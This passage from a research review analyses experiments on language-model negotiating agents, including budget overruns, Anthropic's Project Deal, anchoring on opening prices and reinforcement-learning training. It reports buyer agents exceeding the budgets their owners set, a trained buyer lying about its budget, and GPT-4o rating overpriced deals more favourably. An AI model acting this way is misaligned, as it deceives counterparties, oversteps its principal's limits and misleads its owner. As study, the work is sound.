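| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the list price, so all the breaches in the first column came from budgets below the list price. At those budgets, Qwen2.5-7B must have overspent about 20% of the time. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

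Oddly, o3 bargained best on price but broke its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o mini. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where accepting an offer took a formal command, o3 almost never broke its limit. The way Zhu and colleagues recorded deals may explain some of the difference. GPT-4o took the price from the seller's messages and judged from the conversation whether the buyer had agreed, so a buyer that replied warmly to an expensive offer could appear to have accepted it. Such misreadings could account for some of the smaller numbers in the table, though Qwen2.5-7B's are probably too large for that.

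Some buyers with the biggest budget paid more than the list price, although they knew what it was. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, the seller named a price close to that amount, and the buyer accepted. On the Camry, a buyer could lose up to $5,399 this way. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid above the list price, but the other four models sometimes did.

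According to the paper, the buyers were told not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. A summary of the prompt includes this instruction, but the full prompt in the appendix doesn't. If the buyers never received it, revealing their budgets was naive rather than disobedient. Paying more than the list price was a mistake whether or not they received it.

Buyers also got smaller discounts when they had more money. The average discount fell by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with generous budgets stop trying, but part of the drop comes from the budgets themselves, since a buyer with $21,596 to spend on the Camry has to get 20% off to stay within its budget. The overpayments are better evidence, because a budget above the list price doesn't rule out any reasonable deal.

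Other failures benefited neither side. Weak models acting as buyers with low budgets sometimes kept asking for a discount until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had stated its final price.

### Opus and Haiku sell the same bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for a week in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the employees couldn't step in.

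Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees learned about the two models, and which market was real, only after filling in a survey.

The real market was one of the two markets that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. The evidence on unequal models therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out, although the goods existed and their owners had said what they wanted for them.

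This is a better test than Zhu and colleagues' in one respect. Chance decided who got which model, and each person's goods and instructions stayed the same from one market to the next. Anthropic found these differences:

| Comparison | Advantage of Opus over Haiku |
|---|---|
| The same item, sold by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other (44 items) | $3.64 higher price |
| Opus as the seller, estimated from all four markets | $2.68 higher price |
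| Opus as the buyer, estimated from all four markets | $2.45 lower price |
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |

The average price was $20.05, so the amounts in the second and third rows are each 12% or 13% of it. An item was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, though that difference could be due to chance.

In one market Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. In another, Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The Opus agent that paid $65 had carelessly advertised that it had up to $100 to spend, much like the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment who revealed their budgets.

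Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. These averages seem to cover different goods, so the $5.55 difference may not be due only to the weaker buyer. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items, Haiku paid $2.45 more than Opus did, less than half that difference. Even $2.45 may overstate the effect of weaker haggling, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may also have been better at finding bargains.

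### Whether instructions could make up for a weaker model

Some of the employees wanted their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for the asking prices, Anthropic put the difference at about $1, which wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

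For buyers, this evidence is weaker than it seems. Anthropic estimated that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778. Those figures imply a margin of error of almost $4 either way, so the experiment couldn't rule out that aggressive instructions save a buyer $2.45, as much as having Opus does. The employees also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways.

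Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment that didn't involve money. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone went home with a book.

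The cooperative agents accepted a book they had ranked lower twice as often as the ruthless ones. Clubic reports that, on a score based on Claude's ranking of the books, ruthless agents did only 0.02 points better than cooperative ones, while agents using Opus did 0.12 points better than agents using Haiku. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and concluded that the model mattered more than the instructions.

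An agent could do well on that score and still bring home the wrong book. When the employees ranked ten books themselves, the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. If the agents were equally accurate about the books they traded, then for every ten swaps that looked like improvements to them, about six would please their owners and four would do the opposite. Anthropic says that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about people's tastes. (In Project Deal, one agent had bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.)

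Prompts can still matter. In the MIT competition, Vaccaro and colleagues found large differences between agents that all used the same model. Entrants could tell an agent to plan before it spoke, or to trick its opponent into listing its offers, whereas Anthropic mainly compared more and less aggressive bargaining. Telling Haiku to be tougher probably won't make it as good as Opus, but a more detailed procedure might help.

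### Exploitation or skill

Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that "stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal", but their paper's figures suggest that the opponent's strength had little effect on the deal, at least when the weak agent was selling.

When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it gave all buyers nearly the same average discount, including other weak models. The best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller.

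A seller that makes large concessions to any buyer who asks is probably making a systematic error, and every buyer gains from it. Taking advantage of this error meets the definition of exploitation, but it doesn't require a stronger model. A simple agent that always asked for 20% off might do about as well against GPT-3.5 as DeepSeek-R1 did.

The overpayments are the clearest case of exploitation. A seller gains by asking for the buyer's budget, because certain models will reveal it and then agree to an unreasonably high price. Another seller could use the same question on the same models. Selling below cost is also an error that benefits the buyer, but the buyer may have only refused to pay more.

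The price differences in Project Deal are harder to classify. Haiku's sale of the bicycle for $38 would have been a loss only if the owner's minimum had been higher. Opus sold it for more, perhaps only because it set a better asking price. Anthropic's calculation also treats the effects of the buyer's and seller's models as separate and additive, so it can't show whether Haiku did especially badly against Opus. To find out, researchers could send both models the same series of bids and see whether only Haiku reacted to details that shouldn't matter, such as a buyer's claim that other people were asking similar prices for worse goods.

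General ability seems to explain most of the differences in bargaining. Zhu and colleagues combined their measures of negotiation into one score, which had a correlation of 0.93 with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Better negotiators also made fewer of the errors described above, but that correlation, −0.67, was based on only six models. Six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven.

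At the end of 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* relayed a Yale announcement about five leading models bargaining with one another, but named neither the models nor the winner. This is very probably Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, because the description matches and Bergemann is an economist at Yale.

GPT-4.1's loss-making sales to o3 in that tournament are the best evidence that a strong model can profit from an error other opponents don't trigger. But the results don't show whether o3 found a weakness and used it or bargained in a way that happened to confuse GPT-4.1.

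### Losses that the losers didn't notice

In Project Deal's survey, employees rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

The fairness ratings may not be able to show this. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, ratings from people who thought Haiku had sold too cheaply would have offset ratings from people who thought it had paid too much, so the average could stay near 4 even if everyone had noticed.

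Other parts of the survey don't have that problem. People rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.217 points higher than with Haiku's on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also ranked the four markets by everything their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

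With so few people surveyed, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. So some employees may well have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to confirm. But they had also seen the results side by side, whereas in a real market, a person whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 normally never learns that another agent would have got $65.

The amounts were also small. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average person made about 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales. By Anthropic's estimates, a person who had Haiku handle all of those purchases and sales would lose about $14 in total. If prices for similar goods had a standard deviation of $10, a person would need roughly 500 deals, half with each model, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The average person would have to take part in more than 90 markets like Project Deal to make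 that many deals.

This is a problem for the argument that competition removes errors, because that argument depends on the losers changing their behavior or running out of money. The owner of the bicycle has $38 and a completed sale, so they have no reason to complain, rewrite the agent's instructions or pay for a better model. A developer that relied on user satisfaction to find faults would also get little warning. When Anthropic asked, 46% of people said they would pay for an agent like this.

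The person who wanted a $500 iPhone and was billed $900 would notice immediately, but a buyer who paid 2% too much might not. Complaints could therefore lead developers to stop agents from exceeding their budgets while the small overpayments continue. An agent that never exceeds its budget may also seem more trustworthy, which could make its owner less likely to check the prices it pays.

A large merchant can detect small losses more easily than a customer can. It may sell the same phone thousands of times, so it can try different language models and compare the prices they get, much as Anthropic did by running its market four times. A customer who buys one phone has nothing to compare. If merchants correct their agents' errors and customers don't, repeated trading could widen the gap between them.

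### Lawyers and rules for negotiating agents

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to Clubic's summary of the report, the company wanted to know how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. It was also considering when an agent should stop and consult its user, and how much to distrust the opposing agent. Another idea was a signed document setting out the agent's task and rules. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

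An agent that had to ask before going over budget wouldn't have bought the $900 iPhone. A more suspicious one might have refused to tell the seller how much it could spend. But neither safeguard would have helped the owner of the bicycle, who would probably have approved the $38 sale if Haiku had asked. To see the loss, the owner would have needed to know what similar bicycles were selling for, or what a stronger agent could get.

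Better agents may also cost more. OpenAI offers its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers to its Pro and Business Premium plans, according to Clubic. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study, told the Financial Times that such agents could help people who have never had the time or money to hire a negotiator. She also warned that they could increase inequalities in bargaining power if well-off people get the best ones first.

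## Do newer models still follow the opening price?

In 2024, the evidence that opening prices influence final prices was only a correlation, found in GPT-4. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the test with newer models, found even higher correlations, and concluded that better reasoning hasn't removed the bias. But some features of their experiment can produce a high correlation even when buyers make no mistake.

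### Claude and Gemini take the 2024 test

Ríos and colleagues drew limits at random from the same ranges as Bianchi and colleagues, 20 to 40 for the seller and 60 to 80 for the buyer, and the seller always made the first offer. The wider study included six models, but the published anchoring results cover only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each played 100 games against itself.

The researchers converted every opening and final price into a share of the surplus, with 0 at the seller's limit and 1 at the buyer's. They then calculated the rank correlation between opening and final shares at three temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

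| Temperature | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Claude's rise from 0.71 to 0.90 is too big to be chance, assuming 100 games at each temperature. Ríos and colleagues call the rise counterintuitive. It doesn't have to mean that the buyer became easier to influence, because a correlation also depends on how much the opening prices vary. If Claude's sellers varied their opening prices more at a higher temperature, the correlation could rise even if each extra unit on the opening price had the same effect as before.

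The sellers' opening prices clustered on 50 and other multiples of 5, almost regardless of cost. Ríos and colleagues suggest that opponents might exploit this predictability. It partly protects the seller, because a buyer who hears "50" learns little about the seller's cost. But it can also limit the seller's profit. A seller with a cost of 40 who opens at 50 can get at most a quarter of the surplus from a buyer who values the object at 80.

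The clustering also creates a problem for the correlation. Suppose every seller opened at exactly 50 and every pair settled at exactly 45. The opening price couldn't explain any differences in the final price, because neither would ever change. The shares would still rise and fall together:

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Opening share | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 75% | 62.5% |
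| 20 | 80 | 50% | 41.7% |
| 40 | 60 | 50% | 25% |
| 40 | 80 | 25% | 12.5% |

If final prices instead varied at random around 45 with a standard deviation of 3, the shares would have a rank correlation of about 0.75, close to Claude's result. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation would be about 0.9, close to Gemini's. Real openings weren't all 50, so this doesn't prove that the correlations are artificial. But part of each correlation comes from dividing both prices by the same surplus, and the paper doesn't show how large that part is.

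The opening price also limits the final price, because a buyer has no good reason to pay more than the seller asked. Most final prices in these games were close to the opening price. A buyer that always accepted the first price would produce a perfect correlation between the two. That could cost its principal a lot, but the buyer would be failing to bargain, which is different from letting the opening price distort its judgment of a fair price.

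### When an opening offer is good information

Liang and Xu have much more data on openings, from 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. The buyer opened half of the negotiations and the seller opened the rest. Each contract set a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer knew whether average demand would be 40 or 80 units, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely.

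These are the correlations between the opening terms and the final ones:

| Who opened | Term | All buyers | High-demand buyers | Low-demand buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Quantity | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
| Buyer | Payment | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Seller | Quantity | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
| Seller | Payment | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

Two sensible agents would produce a number close to 0.911, so the figure alone doesn't show very strong anchoring. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60, so a unit is worth making if it has at least a 50% chance of selling. The most profitable quantity is therefore the average demand, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. Buyers who opened asked for an average of 77.8 units in the first case and 41.6 in the second. A seller who hears a request for 78 units learns that demand is probably high and should agree to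 a quantity close to 78, because a larger order creates more profit for the two sides to share when demand is high.

Opening and final quantities can be highly correlated across all buyers even if the opening has no effect on the final quantity among buyers of the same type. For example, if high-demand buyers open and settle at around 78 units and low-demand buyers at around 42, with a standard deviation of 5 units within each type for both quantities, the correlation would be 0.93.

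Sellers who opened didn't know the demand and proposed 60.5 units on average. The talks then moved toward 80 or 40 units depending on the buyer, which explains the low correlation of 0.164. Liang and Xu conclude that sellers' openings are weaker anchors than buyers' openings. For quantities, that conclusion depends on pooling the two types of buyer. Within each type, the correlations are similar whoever opened, and the differences could be due to chance. The correlations differ clearly only for the payments of low-demand buyers, at 0.628 against 0.478.

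Even the correlations within each type don't prove a bias, because they combine nine models and four settings for the two sides' patience. An impatient buyer has a good reason both to open with a higher payment and to accept one. Results also differed widely by model, with Qwen3-Max buyers getting 91% of the surplus against their own model and GPT-5.2 buyers getting 38%. If each model has a usual opening and a usual final price, the two will be correlated across models even if no agent responds to an opening. Comparing only negotiations with the same model, patience, buyer type and opener would remove this problem, but would leave just 15 negotiations in each group.

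Opening first also brought little advantage in Liang and Xu's experiment. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. By contrast, in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments with people, whichever side opened got the better deal, and in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, prices were lowest when the buyer opened. Liang and Xu's agents may have opened too modestly to benefit.

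Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus, and against the top models from OpenAI and Alibaba it got 67% as the buyer and 48% as the seller. Liang and Xu think its aggressive openings were decisive against opponents that made softer counteroffers. That is plausible, but Gemini also reasoned more explicitly about each side's patience, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of its openings.

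Opening offers commonly correlate with final terms when people negotiate, too. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), human players who opened more aggressively got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. Correlations calculated only from completed deals leave out this risk.

### How to separate anchoring from a reasonable inference

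How much a buyer should infer from an asking price depends on how much sellers' costs and markups vary. Suppose the asking price is the seller's cost plus a markup, and that both vary independently from seller to seller in a roughly normal distribution. For every extra dollar on the asking price, the buyer should raise its estimate of the cost by

w = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_m²)

where σ_c is the standard deviation of costs and σ_m that of markups. If they are equal, w is one half, so a buyer who sees a price $10 higher should think the cost is $5 higher. If the buyer aims for the midpoint between the seller's cost and its own value, it should pay $2.50 more. If markups vary twice as much as costs, w falls to one fifth and the buyer should pay only $1 more. Anchoring is whatever the buyer pays beyond this.

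In the apartment example from Takenami and colleagues, when the seller opened $200 higher, the final price was $300 higher. Even if the whole $200 had reflected a higher cost, aiming for the midpoint would have raised the price by only $100. But this example compares only two conversations.

In a cleaner test, a simple program would play the seller. With the limits fixed, it would open at a random price and make the same concessions regardless of the opening price. The researchers would tell half of the buyers that the opening price was random. If those buyers still paid more after a high opening, they would be anchoring, because they would know the number contained no information. If only the other buyers paid more, the researchers could compare the increase with the formula to see whether it was excessive.

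*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for bargaining agents, already uses part of this design. Its software calculates the opponent's first offer from the opponent's limit and a random degree of harshness, so an agent can't easily work out the limit from the offer. Researchers could compare games with the same limits but different degrees of harshness, provided the opponent's later moves don't also depend on the harshness.

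Outside negotiation, researchers can rule out the information explanation by using plainly arbitrary numbers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured how numbers in a question changed the probabilities that six open-source models gave to different answers. The answers mostly moved toward the number, by amounts that varied a lot between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes related work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models with low confidence in an answer were easy to sway even when the answer was right. A bargaining agent that isn't sure what a used bicycle is worth may be similarly easy to sway. But these experiments used single questions, with no opponent or counteroffers.

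### The first quote in a market of 22 agents

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* ran ten double auctions each with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all using the same model, with price limits between $0.75 and $3.25.

In the GPT-5.4 markets, once one side had posted a quote, agents on the other side almost always opened at their own limit. In the only exception, the agent accepted the first quote immediately. For example, after a seller asked $3, a buyer with a limit of $2.50 would bid $2.50, giving up all possible profit, when it could have bid $1.50 and raised its offer later. With GPT-5.4-mini, the pattern reversed in some markets, where the side that moved first opened at its limit and the other side tried to make a profit.

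The software randomly picked which agent acted, so chance decided which side quoted first. This allows a fair test of whether seeing an opponent's quote changes behavior, and it clearly changed GPT-5.4's. But the test doesn't show that the price in the quote mattered. If a buyer bids $2.50 whether the seller asks $2.75 or $3.25, it is reacting to having seen a quote and ignoring the price.

The buyer may have copied its bid from the prompt, since each request for a bid ended with a reminder to go "no higher than your reservation price". That can't be the full explanation, because agents on the side that moved first got the same kind of reminder and opened at a wide range of prices. Researchers could test what role the reservation price played by posting the first quote themselves and varying it.

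The researchers didn't measure whether the first quote lost its influence over the five rounds, although the agents could see the full history of the market. The average price in the GPT-5.4-mini markets fell from $2.33 in the first round to $2.13 in the last, approaching the $2 that economic theory predicts. This fall is consistent with high early quotes losing their influence, but it could have had other causes. Prices in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini markets did not move steadily toward $2.

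The researchers have released their data, so anyone could check whether markets that opened with a high quote kept higher prices. With ten markets per model, though, the correlation between opening quotes and later prices would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

Early quotes can also last because agents usually improved on the best offer by only one cent. If the lowest asking price is $3 and the highest bid is $1, closing the gap takes 200 such changes, and each round had at most 300 turns. The first quotes could therefore affect prices for most of a round even if every agent judged the goods perfectly.

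### Whether reasoning or a warning helps

Takenami and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that newer kinds of model resist the opening price. They kept the seller's model the same and compared ordinary models as buyers with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The table takes the average effects of a high opening price and applies them to the apartment, with and without a warning to the buyer about the tactic.

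| Buyer | Seller | Extra paid when the seller opened high | Extra paid when the buyer had a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | $271 | $228 |
| o1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | $286 | $143 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | $293 | $143 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | Qwen2.5 | $186 | $0 |

Takenami and colleagues state in their abstract that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. QwQ was less prone to it than Qwen2.5, with or without a warning. But o1 did better than GPT-4o only with the warning. Without it, the high opening price hurt o1's results about as much as GPT-4o's. The comparison between Qwen2.5 and QwQ is more useful because QwQ's developers built it from Qwen2.5, so the two probably have more in common than GPT-4o and o1.

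Of the 50 cases in which o1 and GPT-4o both had a warning and faced the same opening price, o1 paid less in 35. For the apartment, the seller opened at $2,850 and settled for $1,950 with o1 and $2,400 with GPT-4o. This is weak evidence about anchoring, because o1 was a tougher buyer even when the seller opened normally. Its average advantage then was equivalent to about $180 on the apartment.

The warning reduced the loss for every ordinary model tested, by about a sixth for GPT-4o, a quarter for GPT-4, a third for Llama 3 and half for Qwen2.5. The rest of the loss may come from anchoring, tougher bargaining by the seller, or both.

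A buyer agent that has lost money this way may not report a problem to its principal, and could even describe the purchase more favorably than if it had paid less. In 32 of 50 pairs of conversations that Takenami and colleagues examined, GPT-4o gave higher satisfaction ratings after a high opening price, although it generally paid more. They suggest that a big discount from an inflated price looks like a success.

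Later work is less encouraging about reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models for six cognitive biases and found that the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. Asking models to restate the anchor before they answered did lower anchoring on all five test questions, although it raised it in DeepSeek-V3. The result wasn't statistically significant, but it hardly could have been with only five questions, since even five improvements out of five give p = 0.0625 on a standard two-sided sign test.

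These results come from separate questions, so they may not carry over to bargaining. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, GPT-5.2 reached deals faster when they increased its reasoning effort, but the split of the surplus didn't change significantly. However, both sides used GPT-5.2, so a more persuasive seller might have offset the buyer's greater resistance to influence.

The opening offer doesn't fix the price by itself, and what happens afterwards can matter just as much. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), buyers made almost identical opening offers in English and Korean, but sellers conceded much more in Korean. The average agreed price was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean, on a scale where lower is better for the buyer. Part of this gap may come from differences between the languages in which negotiations ended in a deal.

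*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compared two ways of getting buyers to think before they spoke. One method led to opening offers that were lower by 3.74% of the listing price and final prices that were lower by 1.95% of the listing price. The difference in final prices was therefore about half the difference in opening offers. The lower opening offers may not explain all of the savings, because the thinking method could also have changed the buyers' later moves.

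### Comparing old models with new ones

No experiment has yet put older and current models through the same controlled test of anchoring in a negotiation. The available comparisons all differ in ways that could affect the answer:

| Comparison | What gets in the way |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2024 (0.716) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.78) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.91) | The later figures use shares of the surplus, the models come from different companies, and both the buyer and the seller changed |
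| GPT-4 in 2024 with the nine models in Liang and Xu's experiment | The later agents negotiated a quantity as well as a payment, and an opening quantity could reveal the buyer's demand |
| Ordinary models with o1 and QwQ | The seller stayed the same, but these models are now old |
| GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.4 | The models belong to the same generation and differ mainly in size |

The first comparison is the closest to a repeat of the 2024 test, and it shows no sign of improvement. Claude's 0.78 is not significantly different from GPT-4's 0.716. Gemini's 0.91 is higher by more than chance would explain, but the conversion to shares might account for the difference. Ríos and colleagues are therefore right that newer models haven't been shown to resist anchoring, but their data don't show that the bias is as strong as before.

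The evidence from 2026 also gives little reason to expect a more capable model to be safer. GPT-5.4 gave up its profit after an opponent's quote more consistently than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, whatever the cause. QwQ, which its developers trained to reason at length, still shows the clearest improvement. It cut the cost of a high opening price by more than a third, even without a warning. The buyers in that experiment kept no memory between negotiations, so QwQ couldn't have learned this from overpaying.

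## 2026: training agents on the results of their own negotiations

In 2026 researchers trained models by having them negotiate thousands of times and adjusting their parameters according to the results. This training could raise an agent's profits by making it harder to exploit, for example by teaching it to keep to its budget under pressure. It could also raise profits by making the agent better at exploiting others, for example by teaching it which opening offers a particular opponent gives in to.

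### How an agent learns from the surplus it wins

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to negotiate as a buyer. In reinforcement learning, software scores what a model does and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The rewards are "verifiable" because the software can calculate them from the price and the two sides' limits, without anyone judging how well the agent negotiated.

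Each round of training had four steps:

1. The software picked 64 products from a list of 802 sold on Amazon. Each came with a budget for the buyer and a cost for the seller.
2. The buyer bargained over each product eight times, sending up to six messages each time. The eight attempts differed by chance.
3. The software scored every attempt.
4. It compared the eight scores for each product, then adjusted the buyer's parameters so that what the buyer wrote in the better attempts became more likely and what it wrote in the worse ones became less likely.

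The seller was a frozen copy of the same model, meaning that it didn't change while the buyer trained against it. After 60 rounds, the buyer had been through about 30,700 negotiations, twice as many as in Bergemann and colleagues' whole tournament.

The reward for a deal was

R = (B − p) / |B − c|

where B is the buyer's budget, p the price and c the seller's cost. One of the products was a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had a budget of $56. These are the rewards for some possible outcomes:

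| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deal at $30 | 0.79 |
| Deal at $50 | 0.18 |
| Deal at $56 | 0 |
| No deal | 0 |
| Buyer offers more than $56 | −1 |

Because the software compares attempts with one another, training can discourage behavior that led to a profitable deal. If the average score across the eight attempts was 0.3, training would make the $50 deal less likely, even though it left the buyer $6 better off. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, every deal scores below zero, so the buyer does best by walking away. The formula does not reward honesty or penalize lying.

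### A very low opening offer

Liu and colleagues kept the cologne out of the training set and used it to compare the buyer before and after training:

| | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's offers | $50, $56 | $10, $25, $30 |
| First price the seller asked for in reply | $60 | $30 |
| Final price | $56 | $30 |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 0% | 79% |

The surplus was $32.76. The trained buyer paid $30, which gave it $26 of the surplus (79%) and left the seller $6.76. The untrained buyer had announced that $56 was its maximum, and the seller took the whole surplus.

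The seller had the same cost in both conversations, but it asked for half as much after a $10 offer as after a $50 offer. That looks like anchoring, though two conversations can't prove it. The seller could also have reasoned that a buyer who offers $10 probably doesn't have much money. That would have been a fair guess about the untrained buyer, which tended to open close to its budget, but badly wrong about the trained buyer, which opened at less than a fifth of its budget. A seller that could learn might stop lowering its price in response to such offers, but a frozen one would keep doing so.

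The trained buyer also lied. It said it could pay no more than $30 when it had another $26 to spend, and the seller accepted.

The buyer opened by saying it was tight on budget and asking to pay $10. In the sample reply in its instructions, a buyer says the same thing and names the same price for an apple listed at $15. Training may have taught the buyer to reuse a line from its instructions that happened to work well on this seller, rather than invent one.

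The buyer's opening offers dropped quickly over the first 12 rounds of training, until the seller was turning down so many that the number of deals fell. From round 20 the buyer opened a little higher and deals recovered. After round 30 it opened lower again but still reached a deal about 90% of the time.

Liu and colleagues attribute the second drop to the buyer learning to persuade the seller over several messages to lower the price. But the buyer may only have learned to time its offers better. Researchers could test this by keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing everything else it says with a bare statement of the price.

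### New opponents and hostile ones

The buyer's average reward on 128 products it hadn't trained on was 0.766, compared with 0.013 before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, scored 0.402 as a buyer against the same seller. Both buyers closed about 92% of deals, but the trained buyer kept 84% of the surplus in them, compared with GPT-5.4's 44%.

The researchers then changed the seller, using GPT-5.4 in one test and telling the original seller in three others to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The last column below shows an estimate of how much of the improvement came from the buyer no longer making offers over budget, each of which lost it a full point.

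| Seller | Reward before training | Reward after training | Offers over budget, before | Offers over budget, after | Part of the gain from keeping to budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.013 | 0.766 | 10.4% | 0.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.274 | 0.408 | 32.4% | 0% | 47% |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 7.8% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 19.0% | 0.2% | 29% |
| Stubborn | −0.369 | 0.117 | 36.7% | 1.2% | 73% |

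Nearly all of the buyer's gain from training against the familiar seller came from better deals, while most of its gain against the stubborn seller came from no longer offering money it didn't have. A real seller could have accepted those offers, so this is good evidence that training made the buyer harder to exploit in at least one way.

The trained buyer's reward against GPT-5.4 was only about half its reward against the seller it had trained with. GPT-5.4 is probably just a tougher seller, because its own reward as a buyer fell by slightly more with the same change of seller, from 0.402 to 0.182. The drop therefore doesn't have to mean that the trained buyer's tactics were tailored to the seller from its training.

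However, the published figures for this test are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues define the buyer's share as an average over completed deals and report a share of 0.408 for the trained buyer. Because it reached a deal in only 75% of these negotiations, its reward should have been about 0.31, but they report 0.408 for the reward too. Even 0.31 would be well above GPT-5.4's result.

The paper describes the begging, insulting and stubborn sellers as adversarial, but each was the same model with a few extra lines in its instructions. None had been adapted to exploit the trained buyer's weaknesses. A seller built to beat this buyer might, for example, ignore every opening offer and wait for the third one.

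### When holding out costs deals

Bergemann and colleagues had more trouble teaching agents to bargain. They first trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that language models had played against themselves. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, one of the leading commercial models.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they reached fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the gain in surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal. An agent has no reason to learn to refuse if it gets no more credit for walking away than for accepting a loss.

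They suggest penalizing agents explicitly for breaking a price limit, training them against a wider range of opponents, and teaching them to respect their limits before teaching them to seek profit. Liu and colleagues included such a penalty, and their buyer gained a larger share of the surplus and reached a deal in 92% of negotiations, up from 73%. That supports the diagnosis, but the two experiments also used different models and opponents.

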